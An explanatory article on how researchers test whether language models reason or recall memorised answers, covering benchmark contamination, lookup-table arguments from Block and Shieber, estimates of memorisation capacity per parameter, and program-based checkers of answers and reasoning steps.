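# Testing whether a language model reasons or recalls, and why memorisation is hard to rule out

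## What it means for a model to reason rather than recall

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, so it answers a question one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers train the model rather than writing the rules it follows. They adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. The strategies a model learns this way are opaque even to its developers, as Anthropic explained in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). A correct answer to a hard question therefore does not by itself show whether the model worked it out or whether the answer, or something very like it, was in the training text.

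### The basic terms

The *training corpus* is all the text and other data that developers train a model on, including data added after the first large training run. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and treated each as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is whether that answer exactly matches the key. Exact matching gives a recalled answer the same mark as a computed one. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 81.3% use exact matching at least in part, and 40.7% use it alone.

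*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes test problems, their answers, or material close enough to give the answers away. Researchers traditionally guarded against it by building a model on one part of the data and scoring it on another. Moritz Hardt explains in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that this no longer works because developers now train models on huge, barely curated copies of the web, and evaluators neither know nor control what was in them. According to Bean and colleagues, a developer's good faith is not enough to prevent contamination. They note that scores drop significantly on newly written questions in the style of GSM8K, and take this as a likely sign that the original questions had leaked into training.

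*Written reasoning*, or chain of thought, is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) traces it to a prompting trick from 2022, when researchers found that models did better on simple logic and maths problems if the prompt included worked examples or asked for step-by-step thinking. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to write these steps without being asked.

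The steps a model writes before its answer can help it recall the answer as well as compute it. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) looked for models reproducing stored values of molecular properties digit for digit. It found significant retrieval in 89 of the 264 cases it mapped, but in only 47 with the models' reasoning at the minimum setting. The researchers could not establish why reasoning helps retrieval. Long reasoning steps are therefore, on their own, poor evidence that a model computed its answer.

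### From exact recall to a new combination

Several cases lie between looking an answer up and working it out. A word problem from *Measuring AI Reasoning*, a guide for researchers (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), makes them easier to see. Sixteen remoras, fish that cling to larger animals, are on a 60-foot dolphin. Each remora is 12 inches long, and a quarter of them leave. The remaining 12 have a total length of 144 inches, or 12 feet, which is 20% of the dolphin's length.

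The table below gives five versions of the problem, each at a different point on the range. We assume that the training corpus contains the first version word for word and ordinary school mathematics, but nothing closer to the later versions than these.

| Point on the range | Test item | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | A 60-foot dolphin has 16 remoras attached, each 12 inches long. A quarter of them swim away. What percentage of the dolphin's length is the combined length of the rest? | 20% |
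| Recall of a paraphrase | Sixteen foot-long remoras cling to a dolphin that measures 60 feet. One in four lets go. Laid end to end, how much of the dolphin would the others cover, in per cent? | 20% |
| Template recall | A 40-foot whale has 25 lampreys attached, each 6 inches long. A fifth of them drop off. What percentage of the whale's length is the combined length of the rest? | 25% |
| Use of a general procedure | A librarian puts 40 books, each 3 cm thick, on a shelf 2 metres long. Readers borrow a quarter of the books, and the next day a third of those left. What percentage of the shelf do the remaining books fill? | 30% |
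| New combination of procedures | Some 12-inch remoras are on a 60-foot dolphin. Exactly a quarter swim away, and the rest still add up to more than 30% of its length. What is the smallest number there can have been at the start? | 28 |

A model that has stored only "20%" passes the first item, and also the second if it can still match the question after rewording, but it fails the whale item. That item requires at least a stored pattern: take away the fraction, multiply by the length of one animal, convert inches to feet, and divide by the length of the host. The pattern doesn't work for the library item, because readers borrow twice and the second fraction applies to what is left after the first. The model needs a way to take a fraction of a remainder as many times as necessary. In the last item, it has to run the percentage calculation backwards, which gives a starting number above 24.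 The next whole number is 25, but a quarter of 25 fish is not a whole number of fish, so the model also has to use divisibility, which gives 28.

*OMEGA* (2025) sets a stricter standard for this end of the range. It separates problems that apply a known method to larger instances from problems that need two distinct skills at once, and it requires that the second kind can't be solved just by applying one skill after the other. The puzzle with 28 remoras would probably not qualify.

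An item's place on the range depends on the training corpus. If somebody posted the last puzzle on a forum and the post ended up in the corpus, that puzzle tests exact recall, as the first problem does. Passing an item also shows only the least reasoning the model could have done. A model may well compute the answer to the first problem even though it could have recalled it.

Experiments have found models at more than one of these points. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) edited the numbers in problems and counted how often models still gave the original answer. This happened in around 30% of cases when the models wrote no new reasoning. When they did, the share fell below 20% in most languages for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters. The paper concludes that models mostly recompute the answer, which fits these results. It also counts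 success on paraphrased problems as evidence against memorisation. That evidence is weaker, because paraphrasing a problem doesn't change its answer, so a memorised answer would still be correct.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how strongly each of 5 million training documents influenced two Cohere models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For mathematical questions such as (7 − 4) × 7, it almost never did, even when the answer was elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents often contained a method instead, in formulas or code, and the same documents tended to influence the answers to many questions of the same type.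 This is good evidence against exact recall, but it helps less in distinguishing template recall from a general procedure, because the questions within each type required the same procedure on different numbers.

### Where the definitions are contestable

Nwadike and colleagues divide the range from memorisation to reasoning into three parts. *Memorisation* is the near-exact reproduction of a sequence of tokens from training, and it typically survives only small changes in wording. *Comprehension*, as they use the word, is association between tokens that holds up under paraphrase. In their example, a multiple-choice question about a man who wants to go where the people are, a model can pick "populated areas" because the words go together. *Reasoning* is a search for intermediate concepts that connect the concepts in the question to those in the answer.

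They also write the search in symbols. The model takes a step f₁ from a question x to a state s₁ = f₁(x), then a step f₂ to s₂ = f₂(s₁), and so on to sₖ = fₖ(sₖ₋₁). It stops at the first state where H(x, sₖ) = 1, which means it has reached the goal. This is a search because the choice of the next step and the decision to stop depend on the intermediate results, not because there are many steps. In the library item the states are 40 books, 30 books, 20 books, 60 centimetres and 30%, and a story with a third day of borrowing would need one more state.

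The definition describes a process, so it is hard to apply to a benchmark, which contains only problems. According to the guide, a model that has seen three questions in the style of GSM8K may have to reason its way through the fourth, while a model that has seen 10,000 may complete the next one by something like muscle memory. Yet the guide lists the remora problem, which is a question of this kind, among its examples of reasoning, even though whether it is one depends on what the model has seen before.

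What counts as comprehension is also open to dispute. Nwadike and colleagues place "grokking" under comprehension. In grokking, a model begins to solve unseen problems only long after it has fitted its training examples. A reader who mainly wants to know whether a model has acquired a general procedure might put at least some cases of grokking outside that category.

A deeper problem is that a model learns every method it has from data. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, note that even when a model draws a new inference, it may remember the rules of inference from training. They treat recall and reasoning as a continuum, and tested this idea by removing the parts of a model's weights most associated with reciting training text. Recitation fell, and so did performance on arithmetic and fact retrieval, but general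 logical reasoning and answering factual questions from a supplied text held up. A single word problem may therefore draw on both ends of the continuum, with planning the solution depending on broadly shared weights and the product 12 × 12 on narrow, specialised ones.

A model can therefore work out an answer for itself using a method it has learned, just as a pupil can divide 144 by 12 using a method from school. This means that the model had stored a method, but not the answer or a pattern that needed only new numbers, and that it had to choose and carry out the steps. The evaluator has to decide and state how general the method must be. Some of the public disagreement over the word "reasoning" depends on this choice. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told Quanta Magazine that models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but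 closer to pattern matching. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that his company's model reasons as a human would.

### Three claims in one certificate

Suppose an evaluator wants to certify that a model reasoned its way to an answer. The certificate would have to support three separate claims:

- the answer and its steps are correct;
- the steps produced the answer;
- the answer was not already available to the model.

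Nwadike and colleagues call written steps *valid* when each is correct by the rules of the subject and all are consistent with one another and the conclusion. They call the steps *faithful* when they reflect the information the model relied on. Steps can easily have one property without the other. A model might recall "20%" and then write four correct lines leading to it, in which case the steps are valid but not faithful, because they did not produce the answer. A model that was not trained on the problem might work through it but fail to convert inches to feet and arrive at 240%, in which case the steps are faithful but not valid. Steps can also have both properties when the model is recalling, as when it recites a solution from its training data and uses each line to produce the next.

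The guide grades the evidence for reasoning in levels. At Level 0, a researcher reports only final scores. Level 1 adds the written steps without testing them. At Level 2, the steps are checked by a checker (a program that accepts or rejects steps by fixed rules) or, failing that, by a judge with a stated rubric. The guide also recommends testing faithfulness by altering a step and seeing whether the answer changes as it should. None of the levels covers the claim about availability, so a result with checked and faithful steps can still be a recitation. The guide addresses availability elsewhere, by advising benchmark makers to release a program that generates fresh problems.

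"Available" also needs a definition, which can use the range from exact recall to new combination. A certificate that rules out exact recall of the dolphin problem is much weaker than one that rules out recall of the template behind it.

A test supports any claim only on certain assumptions. A checker certifies a proof on the assumption that its rules are sound and that someone stated the problem correctly. The whale item rules out exact recall only if the whale is not in the corpus too, which outsiders cannot confirm when the developer keeps the corpus closed. Even a long run of correct answers could in principle come from a memorising machine, an imagined device that looks up every answer in a stored table. Assumptions are always needed because a model's capability is what social scientists call a construct, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026)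 puts it. Nobody can measure it directly, as one measures a person's height, so researchers have to infer it from scores.

### Why the difference matters

People use scores to judge how a model will do on new problems. OpenAI, for example, tracks and forecasts coding ability as part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from AI. In February 2026 it stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software-engineering tasks for testing that ability, partly because of contamination (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

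Suppose a model scores S on a benchmark, recalls the answers to a share c of the problems, and always gets those right. If its accuracy on the other problems is a, then S = c + (1 − c)a, and so a = (S − c)/(1 − c). For a model that scores 80%, accuracy on new problems of the same kind is 80% if it recalled no answers, 60% if it recalled half of them, and zero if it recalled 80%. An evaluator who does not know c cannot tell from the score which case applies. Template recall makes performance on new problems even harder to predict, since the accuracy then holds for problems that fit the template but may collapse for the rest. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) raises this kind of question when it asks whether excelling at problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad carries over to textbook linear algebra in a different format.

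Bubeck finds it more productive to discuss what models can do than how they do it. That is reasonable for a single answer that someone can check, since a correct proof is correct wherever it came from. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts that an opaque system can be useful, and gives the example of AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures. But she told Quanta Magazine that people need models to give right answers for the right reasons if they are to trust them, including in fields where they can't verify the output.

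Hardt compares contamination to students preparing unequally for an exam, where the weaker student may have crammed more. His remedy, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, is to give every model the same extra training on the task before scoring it. This makes the ranking fairer, but it doesn't provide the missing value of c, so we still don't know what accuracy to expect on new problems.

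## How many questions it takes to rule out a lookup table

In the formula S = c + (1 − c)a, a model with c = 1 recalls the answer to every problem on the test, so for that test it is a memorising machine. Philosophers have argued about such machines for decades, mostly over whether behaviour alone can establish intelligence. Their arguments also help an evaluator work out how many correct answers it takes to rule out a stored table.

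### Block's machine

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that would pass by lookup. The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is huge but finite, because typing speed and vocabulary are limited. Programmers would pick out the conversations in which one party's replies are all sensible and record them on tape. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds a recorded conversation that begins with A and types its next line, B. When the judge then types C, the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types the line that follows. It repeats this until the hour ends.

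Block wrote that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and credited all the intelligence in its replies to its programmers. Because it would still reply sensibly to anything the judge typed, he concluded that the capacity to give sensible replies does not establish intelligence, and that how a system produces them also matters. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant moves are no evidence that he can play chess.

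Block knew that his machine was absurdly large. He allowed for 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, which one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't help someone test whether a real machine could be a lookup table.

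### Shieber's physical limit

Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, granted Block's point in principle and calculated how long a test must be to rule out a lookup table in practice. If the judge's side of a conversation carries b bits of information, the judge could say about 2ᵇ different things, and the table needs an entry for each. A table stored in C bits can therefore cover only tests up to about log₂ C bits long. Shieber took 10²⁰⁰ bits as a generous limit on storage in the whole universe, which gives a maximum test length of roughly 670 bits. English carries about one bit per character, so that is about 670 characters or 140 words, less than a minute of speech.

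He worked the estimate out more carefully for *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014). It needs three quantities:

- the density of storage, which he set at one bit per Planck volume, a cube with sides of about 10⁻³⁵ metres. This gives a sphere with a radius of one light-second room for α = 4.8 × 10¹³¹ bits;
- the radius of the store, r = 2.2 × 10¹⁷ light-seconds, which he based on the age of the universe;
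- the rate of speech, β = 16.7 bits a second, from 200 words a minute at five bits a word.

The longest test the store can support is then t = log₂(αr³)/β, or about 610/16.7 = 36.6 seconds.

A store of that size would be useless in conversation, because light takes billions of years to cross it. In a test that lasts t seconds, nothing farther than t light-seconds away can affect the replies. Shieber therefore put a radius of about 36.5 light-seconds into the formula and got 27.2 seconds. Repeating the step with the new radius gives 27.1 seconds, and further repetitions hardly change the result.

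The result depends little on the assumptions, because each extra second of speech multiplies the number of possible inputs by about 100,000. A universe ten times as old would add only 0.6 seconds to the first estimate. With a more realistic store, one mile in radius and holding a terabit per cubic centimetre, the limit is 5.6 seconds.

These limits apply to a table of all possible conversations, but a judge only holds a few, and a small table could contain those few. Shieber solves this problem by comparing the judge to someone throwing darts at random at a partly red board. If many darts are thrown and most land on red, most of the board is probably red. Suppose a machine can handle at most half of all conversations. The probability that it passes more than three quarters of k randomly chosen tests is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A machine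 that passes that many can almost certainly handle more than half of all conversations, and a table covering more than half is also physically impossible.

### McDermott's defence of the table

Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, was willing to imagine the impossible table, but denied that Block had shown it to be unintelligent. He insisted that the table must be complete. Block had suggested a smaller hybrid that combined some stored conversations with tricks like those of early chatbots, but McDermott replied that nobody has found tricks that would shrink the table enough, and that anyone who tries is doing AI research. He estimated that a judge limited to 500 characters and mostly common words could type more than 10³⁶⁷ different messages in a single turn.

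McDermott then asked where the entries would come from. If people wrote them all, the machine would only pass on their recorded thoughts, and he would disqualify it from the test. But if a computer program can model a human mind, other software could turn that program into a table automatically. Compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, already do something similar on a small scale when they replace a loop with its steps written out one after another. Doing this for everything that could happen in an hour's conversation would produce Block's table. No step changes the program's behaviour, and McDermott saw no plausible point at which its intelligence would disappear.

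This doesn't prove that the table is intelligent, because a property can disappear over many small steps even if no single step seems to remove it, as when a heap of sand is taken away grain by grain. But McDermott only needs to show that Block's verdict is not obvious, and he does. The dispute makes little difference to an evaluator, because even a table derived from an intelligent program only retrieves answers that the program worked out earlier, and it can't answer a question outside its entries.

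### The smallest possible table

Shieber's limit is based on the largest store that physics allows. Knowing a program's length gives a much tighter limit. The program cannot be a lookup table of the questions it has answered if even the most compact such table would be longer than the program.

To find the shortest table, suppose it contains m entries, half questions and half answers. The i-th distinct string appears nᵢ times and has a codeword of ℓᵢ bits, so the table takes up L = Σ nᵢℓᵢ bits of the program. The codewords can't all be short, because the program must be able to separate them. Codewords of the given lengths can be chosen to allow this exactly when the lengths satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality, Σ 2^(−ℓᵢ) ≤ 1.

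L is smallest when the sum equals 1, since otherwise some codeword could be shorter. Minimising L under this condition with a Lagrange multiplier λ gives nᵢ = λ ln 2 · 2^(−ℓᵢ) for every i. Adding these equations up gives m = λ ln 2. It follows that 2^(−ℓᵢ) = nᵢ/m, so ℓᵢ = log₂(m/nᵢ), and the minimum length is

L_min = Σ nᵢ log₂(m/nᵢ).

If no string appears twice, this is m log₂ m. A working table would be longer, because the program also needs instructions for searching the table and decoding its entries.

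For example, suppose a program of one million bits seems to append a thousand zeros to any string it receives. If all the questions and answers are different, m log₂ m reaches one million at about m = 63,000. Half of these entries are answers, so about 31,500 correct answers rule out a table. They don't show that the program appends zeros to every string, because it might compute another function that gives the same answers on the strings tested.

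The bound also assumes that the table stores the questions as well as the answers. But a program could store only the answers and use each question to calculate where its answer is kept. If the answers are just yes or no, the program needs little more than one bit for each, so a million-bit program could hold nearly a million answers. Evaluators using the bound should therefore ask questions with long, varied answers.

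### How much a language model can store

A language model's program consists almost entirely of its weights, or parameters, so to apply the bound we need to know how many bits each parameter can store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random sequences of 64 tokens, with 2,048 possible tokens at each position. Each sequence contains 704 bits of information and no pattern, so a model can only predict it by memorising it. The researchers measured how many fewer bits they needed to describe the data when they used the model, and enlarged the dataset until this saving levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

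At 3.6 bits each, 10¹² parameters hold 3.6 × 10¹² bits. The smallest table reaches this length at m = 9.9 × 10¹⁰, so it takes about 50 billion correct answers to rule out a lookup table. Collecting them would take nearly 1,600 years at one answer a second, or 19 months at a thousand a second. The smallest table for a benchmark of 1,000 problems is only about 22,000 bits long, which some 6,000 parameters can hold, so any large model has enough capacity to have memorised an ordinary benchmark.

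We should treat the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter with some caution. The largest models in the random-sequence experiments had 20 million parameters, so a model with 10¹² parameters is 50,000 times larger. Ruling out a lookup table also requires an upper bound on capacity, but Morris and colleagues describe their measurements as a lower bound, because training may not find the best possible weights.

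Other experiments give lower numbers. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) cites a study by Allen-Zhu and Li that found about 2 bits per parameter for facts that models saw 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit for facts they saw 100 times. The study also tested mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. With 32 experts, capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3 although less than a tenth of the parameters were active, so capacity depends mainly on the total number of parameters. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.78 bits per parameter for random labels, and warns that a model may be able to store more than the most it stored in an experiment.

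Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained small models on up to 49,920 random facts. Counting every parameter, they found that capacity levelled off at a little over 2 bits per parameter, which is consistent with this kind of calculation. The width needed to learn all the facts grew only with the logarithm of their number. This suggests that a slightly wider network could store vastly more, but it would also need many more parameters, because each model had a list of numbers for every name in the data. These lists grew with the number of facts and made up 99% of the parameters in the largest experiment.

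The table shows how many correct answers each estimate implies for a model with 10¹² parameters, if all questions and answers are different.

| Basis of the estimate | Bits per parameter | Correct answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 11 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 28 billion |
| Basareh and colleagues | 2.04 to 2.19 | 29 to 31 billion |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 49 billion |
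| Every bit of a 16-bit parameter | 16 | 210 billion |

Only the last row is a true upper bound, since a parameter written in 16 bits can't hold more than 16 bits of information. All the totals are far too large for a practical test. Outsiders also may not know how many parameters a model has. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tries to estimate that number from how much factual knowledge the model holds, starting from a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

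### Random questions from a large space

An evaluator who draws questions at random needs far fewer of them. Suppose a table covers a share c of all possible questions and fails on the rest. If the evaluator draws n questions independently, with every question equally likely, the table answers all of them correctly with probability cⁿ. A table that covers half the questions would answer 20 out of 20 correctly about once in a million attempts. One that covers 99% would answer 100 out of 100 correctly 37% of the time, so a perfect score on 100 questions is weak evidence against a nearly complete table. To rule that out, the evaluator also has to show that no such table could fit in the model.

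Arithmetic is a good subject for such a test because there are infinitely many possible questions. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that a finite rulebook that answers all of them can't be a lookup table. But a model can only read questions up to some length, so a practical test needs a set of questions that is finite but too large to store.

There are 9 × 10¹¹ twelve-digit numbers, so there are 8.1 × 10²³ ordered pairs to multiply. If the training corpus has 3 × 10¹³ tokens and, very generously, every token records the product of a different pair, the corpus covers a share c = 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the pairs. A lookup table made from this corpus would have about a 1 in 27 billion chance of answering one random question correctly, and a chance of about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ of answering two correctly. If the model can also swap the two factors, c at most doubles.

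The model doesn't need a perfect score either. Such a table has a chance of about 4 in a billion of getting even one of 100 random products right, so a model that gets 60 right is not using one. The evaluator has to switch off any calculator or code tool, because the tool might otherwise do the multiplication.

The size of the corpus is an assumption, but the model's size also limits c. With 10¹² parameters of 16 bits, a model holds at most 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. Even at one bit per product, the table could cover no more than 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the space, however much text the developer had used. A handful of random questions can rule out a lookup table, while the size bound needs billions of fixed ones, because a table that does well on random questions must also contain the answers to nearly all the questions the evaluator could have asked but didn't.

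### What a model could still be doing

A model that is not a pure lookup table may still combine a table with a procedure. Schoolchildren multiply long numbers this way, by memorising the 100 products of single digits and learning a procedure for carrying and adding. Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers takes 144 lookups, and the same 100 entries are enough for all 8.1 × 10²³ pairs. Most people would say that the child has worked the answer out. Block's hybrid machine relies much more on stored conversations, and it is less clear whether it works its answers out. Neither the size bound nor random sampling shows how much of an answer comes from storage. Real models may well use mixtures, as the loss of arithmetic in Merullo and colleagues' experiment suggests.

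*Template recall* passes both tests. The problem about lampreys on a whale contains four numbers, so if each can take 100 values, there are 100 million versions. An evaluator who draws versions at random can rule out a table of answers, but a single stored template solves every version, so its c is 1 and it passes any number of these questions. To rule out template recall, the evaluator needs questions that require different methods.

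Random sampling also fails if the questions come from a narrow part of the space. The probability c that the table covers a question the evaluator draws equals the table's share of the space only if all questions are equally likely. People who make up twelve-digit numbers may prefer round ones or ones with repeated digits. If an evaluator's habits limit the questions to a million different pairs, a table of those pairs passes every time, although it covers only about one part in 10¹⁸ of the space.

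Shieber describes the same problem in conversational tests, where researchers call it the "cooked demo". If the judge keeps to topics the machine can handle, the transcript looks convincing to anyone who doesn't know how the judge chose the questions. Some benchmarks avoid this by using a program to draw problems at random from a very large space. That is harder in law or medicine, where nobody can list all the possible questions and examiners tend to write questions like those they have already seen.

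## Checking answers and reasoning steps by program

When an evaluator asks a model a hundred random questions, marking the hard answers by hand takes experts a long time. If the subject has fixed rules, a program can mark the answers instead, and it can often report where the first error is.

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) calls it a soundness error when a checker accepts an incorrect step and a completeness error when it rejects a correct one. Soundness errors are usually worse, because a model can try again after a correct step is rejected, but accepting an incorrect step means certifying faulty reasoning as correct.

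### From finished objects to formal proofs

The least strict kind of checker is a *constraint checker*, which tests whether a finished object has the properties the problem asks for. *MathConstruct* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) provides such checkers for 126 problems from mathematics competitions. One problem asks for an n × n matrix (a square table of numbers) with zeros on the main diagonal, positive numbers everywhere else, and a rank of at most 3, which means that every row is a combination of the same three rows. The checker tests the matrix's size, diagonal, other entries and rank in turn, and returns either "correct" or the condition that failed.

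One solution is to put (i − j)² in row i and column j. Each entry is then zero on the diagonal and positive elsewhere. Since (i − j)² = i² − 2ij + j², every row is a linear combination of (1, 1, 1, …), (1, 2, 3, …) and (1, 4, 9, …), so the rank is at most 3. Finding this construction takes some insight, but a few lines of code can check the result.

For a problem that asks for a matrix, MathConstruct's checker accepts any matrix that meets the conditions, so it needs no answer key. Checking a construction also makes lucky guesses less likely than exact matching does. For one problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad, the older benchmark Omni-MATH accepts the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1 as the answer, while MathConstruct requires a grid of numbers that attains this value. Most problems in MathConstruct come in several sizes. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model in the original comparison,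 solved 60.5% on average, but it solved every size of only 41.3% of problems. GPT-5 later averaged 82.0%.

A *simulator* replays the moves by which a model reached its result. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) built one in *The Illusion of Thinking* for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The simulator takes a list of moves, each written in the form [1, 0, 2], which means "move disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2". For each move, it checks that the pegs exist, that the starting peg has a disk, that the named disk is on top, and that this disk will not land on a smaller one, and then it updates the pegs. After the last move, it compares the pegs with the goal.

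Replaying a solution move by move catches mistakes that readers overlook. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested models on nine puzzles, one of which asks for exactly 4 units of water using jugs that hold 3 and 5. The paper's sample solution takes the contents of the two jugs through (0, 0), (0, 5), (3, 2), (0, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 5), and then states that the second jug holds 4. The paper's own simulator would reject this solution because the second jug holds 5. One more pour, from the second jug into the first, is needed to reach (3, 4).

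Reasoning in ordinary language has no fixed list of allowed steps, so a program called a *step parser* translates each sentence into logic and tests whether it follows from the earlier ones. This is easiest when the sentences have a fixed grammar. PrOntoQA, a benchmark that Abulhair Saparov and He He introduced in 2022, uses sentences such as "Every wumpus is a vumpus" and "Max is a wumpus", with invented words so that knowledge of real things doesn't help. The parser accepts "Max is a vumpus" because it follows from these two sentences. If the problem adds that every vumpus is bitter, a model might go straight from "Max is a wumpus" to "Max is bitter". That conclusion is correct but skips a step, so the parser's designers have to decide how large a step to allow.

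iGSM, which Tian Ye, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the same idea to arithmetic word problems. Its parser tests whether each line of a solution uses only quantities from the problem or from earlier lines, and whether the calculation is right. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after division by 23 counts, so the numbers stay small.

*VeriCoT* (2025) extends step parsing to free text. It translates each step into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties, and passes the translation to Z3, a program that tests whether formulas follow from or contradict one another. If a step contradicts what earlier steps established, VeriCoT records a contradiction. If the step neither follows from nor contradicts them, VeriCoT searches the source text for premises that would support it, and labels the step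 "ungrounded" if it finds none. If several attempts to translate a step fail, VeriCoT labels it "untranslatable".

*Proof assistants* are the strictest checkers, because they accept a proof only if every step follows from stated rules. Here is a complete proof in Lean, a widely used one:

```
theorem chain (p q r : Prop) (h1 : p → q) (h2 : q → r) : p → r :=
  fun hp => h2 (h1 hp)
```

The first line is the statement that p implies r, given a proof h1 that p implies q and a proof h2 that q implies r, where p, q and r are propositions. The second line is the proof, which takes any proof hp of p, applies h1 to get a proof of q, and then applies h2 to get a proof of r.

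In Lean every proposition is a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof of the proposition is an object of that type. Lean's kernel, the small program at its centre, works out the type of each part of the second line and compares the type of the whole with the first line. If the second line were h1 (h2 hp), the kernel would reject it, because h2 needs a proof of q but hp is a proof of p. People and AI systems usually write longer proofs with commands that build these expressions for them. The kernel still checks the finished expression, so an error in a command can't make an invalid proof pass.

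### A right answer from a wrong step

Suppose a problem asks for 16/64 in lowest terms, and a model writes, "There is a 6 on the top and a 6 on the bottom, so cross them out. The answer is 1/4." The answer is right, but the method is wrong, because crossing out the 2s in 12/23 would incorrectly give 1/3.

| Checker | What it tests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint checker | Whether 16 × 4 = 64 × 1, and whether 1 and 4 have no common factor | Accepts |
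| Simulator | Whether "cross out a digit" is a legal move, when the only legal move is to divide both numbers by a common factor | Rejects |
| Step parser | Whether crossing out a shared digit always leaves an equal fraction | Rejects, with 12/23 as a counterexample |
| Proof assistant | Whether the proof of the crossing-out rule holds | Rejects, since a false rule has no proof |

The three checkers reject the mistake only if their input includes the model's reason for the step. If the simulator gets only the two fractions, without the name of the move, it can't distinguish crossing out the 6s from dividing both numbers by 16. If the step parser translates the model's reasoning as "16/64 = 1/4", it accepts the step because the equation is true. Lean also accepts the step if someone formalises the equation without the rule.

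### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used simulators to measure how well models solve puzzles of increasing size. They preferred puzzles to mathematics benchmarks because benchmark problems may be in the training corpus and a puzzle's size is easy to vary.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 |
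| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty cell, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern |

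The study took 25 samples at each puzzle size and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens. Models without long written reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. Near that point, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. In the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, putting the solution method in the prompt hardly changed the size at which accuracy collapsed. The paper concluded that these models fail to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

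The simulators also recorded the first wrong move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, but only about four in River Crossing before going wrong. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that large River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web, so the models had probably seen fewer of them in training. If so, some of the long correct runs in the Tower of Hanoi reflect familiarity with the puzzle.

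Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out a serious mistake in the original experiments. They included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, which have no solution. The simulator accepts only lists of moves that reach the goal, so a model that correctly replied "impossible" failed. A simple search could have prevented this. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat is on one of two banks, so there are only 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements to check.

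The revised paper leaves out these cases. The researchers answered that performance mostly collapsed at three pairs, which is solvable. That holds for the models they tested, but Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs, or even with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few routes work. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

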